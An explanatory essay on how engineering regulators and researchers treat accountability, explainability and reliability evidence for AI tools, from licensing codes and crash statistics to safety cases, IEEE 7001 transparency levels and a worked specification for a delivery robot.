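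More records do not necessarily mean better explanations. The ACEC Research Institute interviewed 21 people, including firm leaders, public owners, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. They generally saw little point in logging every exchange with an AI tool, and cared more that engineers could explain their decisions. The institute chose its interviewees for their experience, so their views may not represent the profession. Still, the point seems right for the pipe model, where a page on why the engineer overruled the model on six streets would help an investigator more than a file of every output.

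Most of this guidance makes engineers answerable to clients, reviewers and regulators. PEGNL does want the public to be able to assess the basis for an engineer's conclusions, and under the British statement engineers should communicate clearly and accessibly about risks and trade-offs. But a duty to satisfy a licensing board is of little use to a resident whose street has flooded. The seal on the plan means that somebody should be able to explain it, but it doesn't give the resident a right to hear the explanation.

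The codes say less about bias, and some, including the Texas, North Carolina and Alberta texts, do not mention it. NCEES wants engineers to monitor AI models for biases so that outcomes are fair. The British statement tells engineers to test evidence "objectively and without bias", which concerns their own judgement more than a model's errors. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Ontario's regulator also adopted, covers bias most fully. It warns about unrepresentative training data and about users who trust a system's output over their own knowledge without good reason. The invented utility could have both problems if its records miss leaks in one district and its engineers accept the resulting low rankings. PEGNL asks for a check on whether a tool performs consistently across relevant conditions or populations. An engineer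 could do this by inspecting some low-ranked mains in every district.

### Does the engineer have to be able to do the work without the AI?

Suppose an AI assistant proposes a steel beam to span six metres and carry an evenly spread load of 10 kilonewtons per metre. If the beam simply rests on a support at each end, the largest bending moment is *wL*²/8, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the span. That gives 10 × 6² / 8, or 45 kilonewton-metres. An engineer can compare this with the strength of the proposed beam in a few minutes, without knowing how the assistant chose the beam. North Carolina's reproduction rule adds no work here, because a careful engineer would do the calculation anyway.

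By contrast, nobody can work by hand through the millions of weights in a neural network that looks for cracks in photographs of a concrete bridge, and running a second copy would still mean using an AI program. If reproducing the output means repeating the network's calculation, the guidelines ban the tool. But an experienced inspector can look at the same photographs and mark the cracks. This kind of reproduction is probably closer to what the board intended, since it also tells licensees not to use AI on work in which they lack established competence. The rule requires only that licensees be capable of reproducing the output, so the inspector would not have to go through every photograph again. Under British Columbia's advisory, engineers similarly consider in their risk assessment whether they could have got the same result by conventional methods.

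The pipe model fails the reproduction rule even on this generous reading. No engineer can look at a main's age, soil and pressure and arrive at a 7 per cent chance that it will break this year. A physical model backed by inspections would probably rank the mains differently, so engineers could use it to check the pipe model's results but not to reproduce them. A simpler statistical formula fitted to the same records would come closer but still produce a different list. The utility wants the model because it finds patterns that engineers can't find unaided, and the reproduction rule seems to exclude such tools.

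NSPE's history suggests that regulators will relax such a rule if engineers cannot follow it, as the ethics board did in 1990. But the comparison is weak because the chief engineer in Case 86-2 could ask a colleague why a footing was so shallow, whereas an engineer who asks a pipe model a similar question can't be confident that the answer is true. Some of those colleagues also had licences of their own to lose. The chief engineer could safely do less himself because the people doing the rest could answer for their decisions.

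PEGNL accepts that full verification may be impractical for tools whose internal logic nobody can inspect, and asks instead for closer professional oversight and independent review of the outputs. British Columbia's stricter advisory tells engineers not to rely on AI outputs in projects with safety or environmental risks unless they understand "the underlying processes and reasoning" behind them. A diligent engineer can comply if this means knowing how the developers trained a network and where it tends to fail, but the condition keeps most neural networks out of safety work if it means knowing why the network gave one particular output. PEGNL lists the advisory among its resources but did not adopt this condition.

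Whether verifying the result is enough depends on whether the engineer can check it before anyone relies on it. A reviewer can check the plans in Case 24-2 by measuring the dimensions and looking up the required safety features. The crack detector's results can be checked only in part. An inspector can easily confirm the cracks it marked, but will find the ones it missed only by re-examining a sample of the photographs it classified as crack-free. The pipe model's prediction for a single main can't be checked in this way. Even if a main with a predicted 7 per cent chance of breaking lasts the year, that is little evidence of whether the prediction was good. The engineer can only compare predictions with breaks across many mains, which tests the model overall but doesn't verify its prediction for a particular main.

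The engineer who seals the replacement plan therefore has to explain why it was reasonable to rely on the model. They might describe which records it was trained on, how well it predicted breaks in years held back from training, which pipe materials it handles badly, and which of its rankings they rejected after an inspection. A licensing board could question every part of that account. The account would satisfy North Carolina's duty to answer questions but not, on any natural reading, its duty to reproduce the output. The duty to answer questions is the better rule for learned models because an engineer who signed without looking would still violate it, and it does not forbid a tool merely for doing what people cannot.

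It also has drawbacks. Raybon, who directs the Florida board, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. A busy engineer might glance at a ranking, find it plausible and think of reasons only when someone asks. Having signed, they would still take the blame for a tool they barely controlled. Requiring engineers to be involved throughout and to keep records as they work makes such a cursory review harder but does not rule it out. And once the explanation consists mostly of test results, some people will wonder what the engineer's account adds. One public infrastructure owner told the ACEC Research Institute that they cared "whether the answer is right," not whether engineers used AI.

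### When the AI is part of the product

The guidance so far mostly concerns AI that engineers use to produce work they then sign. The delivery robot's software makes decisions on the pavement, months after its designers have finished, and nobody signs each one. A responsible engineer could answer only for the design, for example by explaining what the robot can detect, when it should stop and how the team tested it.

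In the United States there may be no such engineer. NSPE counts 53 states and territories whose laws exempt some engineering work from licensing, to varying degrees. NSPE wants to abolish these exemptions, which can leave people and companies outside the licensing system even when their work directly affects public safety. Depending on the state, the robot's maker might not need any licensed engineers, so nobody would have to seal the design or show a licensing board that they had been in charge of it.

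NSPE argues that anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as a licensed engineer. It also wants AI systems to be "transparent, explainable, and accountable". In the earlier version of its position, NSPE (2023), it asked only that they be transparent and accountable, so the society that insists most on the engineer's own judgement now wants explainable AI as well. But this is a policy position and does not bind manufacturers.

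Canadian regulators go further in overseeing product development. Engineers Canada's *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Data Science* holds that provincial and territorial regulators have authority over engineers who develop AI tools as well as those who use them. British Columbia's advisory addresses only engineers who use other people's systems, but in Alberta, APEGA requires licensed professionals to authenticate and validate any AI products they create. If a robot hurt a pedestrian in Calgary, a licensed professional might therefore have to answer for its software. In an American state with a broad exemption, the pedestrian would have to rely on the courts, the company's records and any technical standards for transparency that the company had chosen to follow.

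## The case for relying on tests and track record instead

Several philosophers argue that people can reasonably rely on an AI system whose decisions nobody can explain, as long as tests and experience show that it is reliable. A utility would judge its pipe model by how many of the top-ranked mains turn out to be failing, and a city would judge delivery robots by how often they hurt someone. On this view, demanding explanations can do harm, because it may lead people to choose a less reliable system.

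### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made a well-known version of the argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and had by then prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism was still uncertain. London reasons roughly as follows:

1. Experts' explanations are a good guide only where the experts know most of the relevant causes.
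2. In medicine they often do not, so a plausible explanation may well be false.
3. Careful trials can show that a drug or a diagnostic system works even if nobody knows why.
4. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain leads to missed diagnoses and needless tests.
5. Therefore, where knowledge of causes is poor, accuracy should come before explainability.

Medical history supports the second premise. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, but trials showed that this was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group.

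London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts understand the causes well enough to explain their decisions. The argument therefore doesn't justify accepting a beam design without an explanation. Predicting the remaining life of a buried main is closer to medicine, because it depends on soil and workmanship that often nobody recorded.

London does not think a single accuracy figure is enough. Under London's proposal, regulators would approve each system for particular tasks, much as they approve drugs for particular illnesses, and developers would test it in varied settings and then in trials against current practice. London shows why the task matters with the example of a neural network that predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive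 care, but using it to decide who needed that care would have been dangerous. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was accurate about risk under usual treatment, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. That seems right, but somebody still has to notice that the two tasks differ, and reading a model is one way to do that.

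London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024) suggest in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that preferring accurate black boxes may be one too. Buijsman points out that a system's accuracy does not determine how patients fare, because a doctor may ignore its good advice or accept its bad advice. London's trials would partly meet this objection, since they would measure patient outcomes, including the effects of such mistakes.

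### Which decisions need an explanation?

People usually want an explanation as a means to some other goal. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that they should identify that goal and consider other ways to reach it. Buijsman describes three of the goals Krishnan discusses. Decision-makers need to justify relying on an output, and a record of accuracy can do that. They need to avoid discrimination, which auditors can look for by comparing outcomes between groups. And when they disagree with a system, they need to combine its output with their own judgement. Krishnan thinks that knowing which inputs the system used is enough for this.

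Krishnan also doubts that "interpretability" has a precise meaning for algorithms, and warns that an account of what caused an output may not justify it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who, when asked the reason for an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. But self-advocacy, which Vredenburgh made the basis of a right to explanation, is not among the three purposes. A resident who learns that the pipe model is usually right still doesn't know what to say in an appeal.

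Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that whether a decision needs explaining depends on the harm it could do, not on whether a person or a machine made it. A bank should give reasons for refusing a loan, but it need not explain why its software flagged a card payment as suspicious, since the customer can confirm the payment. Robbins argues that requiring all AI to be explicable would prohibit many harmless uses, such as software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software was 93 per cent accurate, against 73 per cent for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins thinks it cannot do harm, because a caller whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. However, Robbins concedes in a footnote that operators might come to rule out a heart attack whenever the software gives no alert.

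By this standard, the delivery robot's three-second pause needs no explanation, but a decision to leave an old main under a street that keeps flooding probably does. Robbins would not let an opaque model make that decision at all. The "catch" in the paper's title is that an explanation only helps people who can already tell acceptable reasons from unacceptable ones, and they could write the acceptable reasons into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

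The utility's engineers could spot an absurd reason for replacing a main, such as the street's place in the alphabet, without being able to write the ranking rule themselves. They know that age, material and soil are proper reasons, but they do not know how much weight each deserves or how they interact, which the model learns from the records.

### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, doubt that explanation methods can justify trust by themselves. Suppose a doctor uses one program to identify skin cancer and a second to show how the first reached its answer, perhaps by highlighting part of the photograph. The doctor needs a reason to believe the second program. If it is also too complex to check, the doctor has the same problem as before, and adding a third program to explain the second would raise it again.

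Their alternative, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They draw on four kinds of evidence of reliability. Developers can compare the system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data, check that its results do not depend on some arbitrary feature of the model, review its past successes and failures, and ask experts in the field to judge it. Expert judgment matters because a system can pass a test for bad reasons. Buijsman gives the example of software that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on an accuracy test, it would not count as reliable, because experts do not consider face shape a reliable sign of criminality.

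But the doctor's problem is less serious than it looks, because if tests can justify believing the first program, they can also justify believing the second. For example, a tester could cover the highlighted part of the photograph and see whether the diagnosis changes. A model simple enough to read doesn't need a second program. Durán and Jongsma themselves suggest adding transparency to their list of evidence.

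They also accept that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. If a reliable system predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately to be safe, while another waits to spare the baby the side effects. The utility has a similar choice between a main under a car park with a 7 per cent chance of breaking and a main beside a hospital with a 3 per cent chance. The model's record can support both percentages, but an engineer still has to explain why one main should come first.

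### How much evidence is enough?

All these arguments need an estimate of how reliable the system is, and for rare failures that takes an enormous amount of evidence. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots crosses roads *n* times without hitting anyone, and each crossing has the same independent chance *p* of a collision. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Statisticians often look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

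(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is called a 95 per cent upper bound because, if the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. A fleet that made 10,000 crossings yesterday without a collision has an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, so that day's record is compatible with an average of up to three collisions a day.

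Deaths on the road are far rarer. The American average in the early 2010s was roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Ruling out a rate that high would take 3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000), or about 275 million, miles without a death. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were no worse than average. Showing that they were at least five times safer would take nearly 1.4 billion miles without a death.

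Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now covered almost the first of these distances. In its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had. It compares its cars with people driving in the same areas over the same period, as Waymo (2026) explained with the previous quarter's figures, and it counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The percentages and differences below are Waymo's, and the approximate totals are calculated from them.

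| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,026 | about 185 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |

Chance could not plausibly explain differences this large. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the general finding with data from about 50 million miles of earlier driving. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile that drivers must report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, the fourth city, their rate was higher than that of human drivers, so a good overall record can hide a worse one in a particular place. The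 comparison also involved some judgement, as IIHS estimated that only 22 per cent of 736 recorded crashes involving several companies' automated cars were serious enough to count.

Waymo's figures leave much more uncertainty about deaths. They combine fatal crashes with those causing serious injury, so they do not show how many people died. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would be only moderately strong evidence that Waymo's cars did better. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways. In an earlier edition of its safety data, Waymo said its human benchmarks were for surface streets, which exclude freeways. Deaths have plausibly fallen along with serious injuries, since similar crashes cause both, but this conclusion relies on knowledge of how crashes hurt people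 as well as on the number of miles driven.

The water utility can test its model more easily. Pipes break often enough that it could compare the model's predictions with hundreds or thousands of breaks within a few years, without waiting for deaths to show whether the ranking is accurate.

### When the past is a poor guide

Hoppe, Hagemann and colleagues, in *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles*, ask why people readily accept licensing human drivers after very few lessons. Part of the answer may be that examiners already know a lot about people. A learner who stops at a red light will almost certainly understand a row of cones across the road, even if the test included none, but nobody can safely assume the same of a machine-learning system.

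Suppose several of a company's driverless taxis enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tries to get around the patrol cars holding back traffic, but nobody is hurt. The company's injury figures would not change. They could stay the same for months while its cars kept entering closed roads, until one injured a road worker.

Most miles include no construction closures, so even a very long driving record may contain few of them. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have noted that Waymo's data came only from urban roads the company had mapped in advance. Construction can make such a map wrong overnight.

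Software updates cause a different problem because, strictly speaking, the miles driven before an update were driven by a different system. An aspirin tablet is the same drug it was fifty years ago, but a company may change its driving software many times a year, if only to correct mistakes. Waymo's total rose from about 220 million to 270 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, so at that pace it would need more than a year to drive 275 million miles with one version. Waymo could reasonably answer that most updates change very little, but an engineer who says this is relying on an explanation of what the update changed, which can't be learned from the mileage.

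Defenders of testing fairly reply that engineers can recreate the construction closure in a simulator, vary the cones, the lighting and the position of the patrol cars, and run a corrected version of the system through thousands of variations. They can see whether the car stops without knowing what any of its network's weights do. An explanation of one car's decision, such as that it misread a gap in the cones as an open lane, would not show whether the correction worked or whether the car would make the same mistake at night. Buijsman, who favours explanations, agrees that developers generally discover such mistakes only through extensive testing and have few ways to fix one beyond retraining the system.

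Still, the engineers have to decide what to correct. If the camera software missed the cones, it needs more examples of cones, but more examples won't help if it detected them and the route planner drove on anyway. The engineers can check the car's logs for evidence of which happened. Some explanation of the failure helps them choose the right fix and tests, though only the tests can show that the fix worked.

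Simulators can mislead too. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet some of its requirements in simulation, until trials on real equipment revealed the limits of the hardware.

### Safety cases

Engineers can combine test results with reasons to expect those results to continue to hold. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with a test, a calculation or an inspection. Farrell and colleagues describe safety cases for a drone that inspects underground mines and must retrace its path and land safely if it loses its signal. They also describe an underwater vehicle whose developers used Goal Structuring Notation,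 a standard way of drawing such an argument as a diagram.

For the invented delivery robot, the broad claim might be that it will not run into a pedestrian in front of it. Suppose it travels at no more than 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 2), or about 0.9 metres. The maker has to show that the speed limit and brakes work, and that the robot detects people from more than 0.9 metres away. If it detected a person in each of 3,000 independent trials, the upper bound on its rate of misses would be 1 in 1,000. Such trials are much more practical than waiting for the fleet to injure someone, and a critic can ask whether they included children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothes.

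A safety case is an explanation under the broad definition that Phillips and colleagues wrote for NIST, because it gives evidence and reasoning about the process behind a system's outputs. It shows why people should expect the robot to be safe, which is what a certifier needs to know, but it would not show a pedestrian why the robot has just stopped. A similar document for the pipe model could show a resident why the utility relies on the ranking, but not why the main outside their home is ranked four hundredth. After an accident, a safety case could help investigators find out which of its claims was false, though not necessarily who should be held responsible.

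The hardest claim to support is often that the tests cover the conditions a system will meet. Farrell and colleagues consider assuring autonomous systems an unresolved problem, partly because developers have to model an unpredictable physical world. But a safety case at least lets others challenge the claim. A safety case for freeway driving, for example, should include a claim about how the cars respond to closed roads. If a car drove into a construction closure, that would be evidence against the claim even if nobody was hurt.

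## How a requirement to explain is written and tested

Suppose a city will allow delivery robots on its pavements only if they are "explainable". Engineers can't build to that word alone, and inspectors can't test for it. "Safe" would be just as hard to use if safety engineers hadn't learned to break it into claims about speeds, brakes and stopping distances. Requirements engineers turn what people want from a system into statements that builders can meet and inspectors can check, and some have tried to do this for explainability.

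### The parts of the requirement

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) builds on a definition by Köhl and colleagues. Under that definition, a system is explainable if some means can produce an explanation of a particular matter, for a particular group of people, in a particular context. Information counts as an explanation if it makes any representative of the group understand the matter in the relevant respect. Leue and colleagues also include the goal of the explanation.

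A usable requirement for the robot might be "When the robot stops within three metres of a pedestrian, its lights and sounds shall show whether it is about to move, so that the pedestrian can decide whether to pass." The matter to be explained is the robot's next movement, the group is pedestrians, the context is a pavement where they have a few seconds to decide, the means are lights and sounds, and the goal is to help them decide whether to pass. A different goal would need different content. A mechanic repairing a robot that stops too often needs to know which sensor triggered each stop, and can wait for that information until the robot is back at the depot.

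Köhl's wording is very hard to meet, because a single confused pedestrian would show that the signal doesn't make "any representative" of the group understand. Leue and colleagues ask only that an explanation contribute to understanding, since people often need several exchanges to understand something. With either wording, a tester still needs a pass mark, such as the share of pedestrians who must understand the signal correctly.

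They also allow one system to explain another. In their example, a man gives up on getting coffee from a smart machine, and an app on his phone tells him later, in a different place, that the machine was being cleaned. A system that explains its own behaviour is a special case, which they call self-explainable. The city should therefore decide whether the robot must explain a stop or the operator's software may do it.

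They first define an explanation by its contribution to understanding. They then revise the definition to require that this contribution be measurable and, in their largest change, that the information be provably correct. They argue that a false explanation defeats the purposes people have for explanations, such as deciding whether to trust a system. They imagine an ambulance driver asking a traffic-management system for a safe way through a junction that the driver can't yet see. If the answer is clear but wrong, the driver may feel well informed and still crash. Such an answer would pass a test based only on whether people said they had understood it.

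The word "provably" in the definition is harder to accept. Leue and colleagues want engineers to deduce explanations from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, but they concede that complete correctness is a problem when modelling the surroundings. Nobody has a provably correct model of a busy pavement, or of a neural network's output for every camera image taken there. A strict reading of the definition would therefore rule out most explanations of the robot's stops. An engineer can still require correctness but replace the proof with a limit on how often an explanation may be wrong, which testers can check.

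### IEEE 7001

The IEEE 7001 standard is the best-known attempt to make transparency testable. IEEE approved it in December 2021, published it in March 2022, and lists it as active (IEEE, 2022). It applies to autonomous systems in general, including those that use machine learning and the data developers train them on.

The draft standard described in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) defined transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information had to be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and meaningful to the recipient. The draft defined explainability more narrowly than usual, as the extent to which non-experts can access the system's internal state and decision-making. An investigator's log therefore counted as transparency but not as explainability, because investigators are experts.

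The draft had five groups of recipients: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists essentially the same five for the published standard. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The table shows the scales for users and accident investigators. The draft columns come from Winfield and colleagues, who abbreviated them for robots, and the published column comes from a summary by Winikoff and colleagues.

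| Level | Users, 2021 draft | Users, published standard | Accident investigators, 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | General information on how the system works, including any relevant data | A device that records and plays back the scene around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | The same information in interactive form | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
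| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | Answers to "why?" about specific cases | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if…?" | Answers to "what if?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

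The main change for users is that the published standard defines level 5, which the draft left undefined. Like the draft, it also requires an event data recorder for investigators. In the draft, the investigators' levels were cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also had to meet the first three, but the users' levels were not, so a designer could provide the simulation without the written manual.

An assessor only has to check whether the feature a level requires is present. This makes the levels practical to use, but also makes the standard as a whole easy to meet. Under the draft, a system complied if it reached level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a decent manual and nothing else would have passed. Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system compliant would be misleading, and say the maker should report the system's level for each group. They recommend using an ethical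 risk assessment to choose the levels. This is a structured review of how a product could harm people, including psychologically and through loss of privacy.

Their working group deliberately set the higher levels beyond normal practice. In 2021 few robots could answer "why did you just do that?" Today a maker could connect a language model to a robot's controls and get fluent answers almost at once. Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT to plan three days in Wellington and then to say why it had suggested a trip to a wine region. It gave several sensible reasons, including the short drive and the scenery, but they had no information on what anyone had done to make sure these were its actual reasons. An assessor who checked only for a "why" function would pass such a system.

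The standard's definition requires honesty, which should exclude invented reasons, but somebody has to test for them. A worked example in an appendix to the standard specifies that clinicians can ask a medical diagnosis system "why?" and "what if?". Winikoff and colleagues point out that the example doesn't specify how anyone would know that the answers match the system's real reasons.

Winfield and colleagues had doubts about the draft. They disagreed about whether a plain log is enough or people need an explanation in context, which may introduce bias or mistakes because the system is interpreting its own behaviour. They also asked whether a neural network is transparent if an engineer can inspect every part without understanding what the parts do together. For some groups of people, they found it hard to decide what to require because it was difficult to foresee what those people would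 want the information for.

Winfield and colleagues also worried that transparency can do harm, citing a study in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model. Transparency can weaken security, because secrecy is often a system's first defence against attackers. It can also expose private facts. For example, a talking teddy bear that explains why it said something may reveal what a child told it. The standard leaves designers to settle such conflicts case by case, through the risk assessment and existing security practice, and gives no detailed advice on how to build the features. Winfield and colleagues reply that an honest assessment is useful even when the result is poor, because it shows what a learning system cannot explain.

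### Other standards and guidance

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) covers the explainability of AI systems from first design to retirement. It sets out what developers, users, auditors, regulators and the people affected by a system may each want from an explanation, and classifies the available methods. This would help the robot's maker choose a method. But it is a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is not yet ready for a full international standard.

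The four principles that Phillips and colleagues wrote for NIST are shorter and more general. NIST published the final version in 2021 as a voluntary report without levels or pass marks. Under the first three principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, recipients should be able to understand this explanation, and the explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. Under the fourth, a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. This fills a gap in the IEEE scale for users, since a robot could answer every "why" question truthfully and still keep driving in snow, where its designers never tested it.

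The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning separates explanations for the people operating a system from the information that developers and investigators need. The agency also asks applicants to decide when an explanation should appear, given how urgent the situation is. It published the second issue of the guidance in 2024 and opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The aviation guidance is the closest of all these documents to an approval process in which an authority can refuse the product.

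IEEE has also planned a standard, P2976, that would set out what a system needs to count as partially or fully explainable. AI Standards Hub's *Standard for XAI* still listed it as a pre-draft in July 2024, more than three years after the project began.

### A specification for the delivery robot

The city could require something like the following. The levels come from IEEE 7001, but the deadlines and pass marks are invented. A real maker would set them after a risk assessment. The "users" here are the operator's remote staff, who watch several robots at once and can take control of one that gets stuck.

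| Recipient | Question | Content | Deadline | Level | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Is it about to move, and which way? | Light and sound for "staying", "going ahead" or "turning" | 2 seconds before it starts or turns | 2, plus the signal | At least 170 of 200 people predict its next action |
| Remote staff | Why did it stop? | The obstacle, rule or fault that caused the stop, with a camera image | 5 seconds after the question | 1 and 3 | No false reason in 60 pairs of staged scenes |
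| Certifier | Why should we expect it to stop for people? | Safety case, test results and a simulation | Before release and before any update to detection or braking | 3 | The certifier's own scenarios give matching results in simulation and on the street |
| Investigator | Which part failed, and why did the robot act as it did? | Log of inputs, decisions and reasons | 24 hours after an accident | 4 | Investigators find at least 9 of 10 planted faults from the log |
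| Lawyer or expert witness | Who knew of the risk, and who accepted it? | Risk assessments and records of design approvals | 30 days after a formal request | 4 | An outsider traces 5 past design changes to the people who approved them |

Picking a level isn't enough, as the case of bystanders shows. As Winfield and colleagues describe the draft, level 1 for the public meant that a robot should be recognisable as a machine, and higher levels added warnings and information about the data it collects. A pedestrian can't learn from any of this what the robot will do next, so the specification adds a signal and a test.

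The two-second deadline follows from walking speeds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in that time, enough to get past a robot about a metre long. Someone walking at half that speed still covers 1.4 metres. The deadline can't apply to emergency braking, because a robot that waited two seconds before stopping would be dangerous.

In the prediction test, 200 people each approach a stationary robot on a real pavement, see and hear its signal, and say whether it will stay, go ahead or turn. Someone who guesses has about a one in three chance of being right. If the true success rate were only 80 per cent, the chance of 170 or more correct answers would be a little under 5 per cent, so a robot that passes with 170 is probably understood by more than 80 per cent of people. The sample should include children, older people and blind people, who cannot use the light.

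The test would be more informative if another 200 people met the robot with the signal switched off. If they predict its movements almost as well, those movements are already clear and the signal adds little. The testers should also count dangerous mistakes separately. A pedestrian who expects the robot to stay still when it is about to move may be hit, while the opposite mistake only delays the pedestrian by a few seconds.

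The test doesn't show that anyone understands the robot's reasons. A signal could correctly indicate that the robot will stay but give a false reason. So the specification gives bystanders only the robot's next action and leaves reasons to the staff, whose answers are easier to check.

The staff's test adapts one that Winikoff and colleagues suggest. Testers stage two scenes that differ in one respect, such as a traffic cone in the robot's path, so that the robot stops in one and drives on in the other. They then ask why it stopped. If the answer mentions only things that were the same in both scenes, such as a narrow pavement, it can't be the full reason. If none of 60 independent pairs produces a false answer, the 3/*n* rule used earlier for collisions gives an upper bound of 5 per cent on the rate of false answers. This bound only covers scenes like those staged, so testers should include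 shadows, reflections and other things likely to fool the cameras.

The specification does not require level 5, continuous and adaptive explanation, for the staff. Someone watching a dozen robots would receive a dozen continuous explanations, most of them about robots doing nothing unusual. Winfield and colleagues recommend writing down such reasons, and do so in their example of a fictional company designing a cleaning robot for hospitals. The company leaves out even the "why" function, since the robot has only a few behaviours and indicates each with lights and sounds. That reasoning would not justify omitting the function from the delivery robot, which meets far more varied situations and sometimes stops for no visible reason.

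### What the log must contain

The draft's level 3 for investigators required a log in an open or industry-standard format, but in 2021 no such format existed for robots in general. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposed one modelled on aircraft flight recorders. The format has fields for sensor readings, motor commands, battery level, sound clips, camera frames, and a code for each decision with the reason for it.

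Nearly all of those fields are optional. A record of the robot's operation needs little more than the time and a checksum, a number that shows whether the data have been corrupted. A maker could therefore follow the format exactly without recording any reasons. The city's specification should require the record to include the decision, the reason for it, and the camera and braking data.

The recorder also overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. If it holds 18,000 records and the robot writes ten a second, the recorder keeps only the last 30 minutes. A robot that clips someone's ankle, carries on with its round and returns to the depot an hour later will have overwritten its record of the accident. The specification should require the recorder to lock the records from the preceding minutes after any collision or hard braking, and whenever a staff member reports a complaint.

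Storing camera frames again conflicts with privacy. The hospital cleaning robot's log contains no personal data, which is possible for a machine with few behaviours. But after a pavement collision, an investigator will want the exact frames, which may show the faces of everyone nearby. A reasonable compromise is to delete most frames within minutes and keep those from just before a collision, encrypted, for investigators only. The maker would lose some data that could have helped improve the robot.

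An engineer tests the log by planting faults, such as a smeared lens or an outdated map, before a series of staged collisions with a dummy. Investigators who don't know what the faults are must then identify them from the log alone. This test is harder than checking that the fields contain data, and closer to what an investigator does after a real accident.

### Where the explanation comes from

A robot can only answer questions about information that it has kept in a usable form, so designers have to plan for explanations early. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design in which all the robot's information passes through one central part, which contains two programs. One makes the high-level decisions by comparing its beliefs and goals with a set of written plans, and the other stores what happened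 and builds explanations from it. The design confines machine learning to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images.

Their example is a wheeled robot that patrols a nuclear waste store, measuring radiation at set points and keeping its distance from the steel drums. On its way from point A to point B, it detects an obstacle and goes to point C instead, and the operator asks why. The explaining program can cite the sensor reading, the belief that something was in the way and the rule against collisions, and attach an image of the supposed obstacle for the operator to check.

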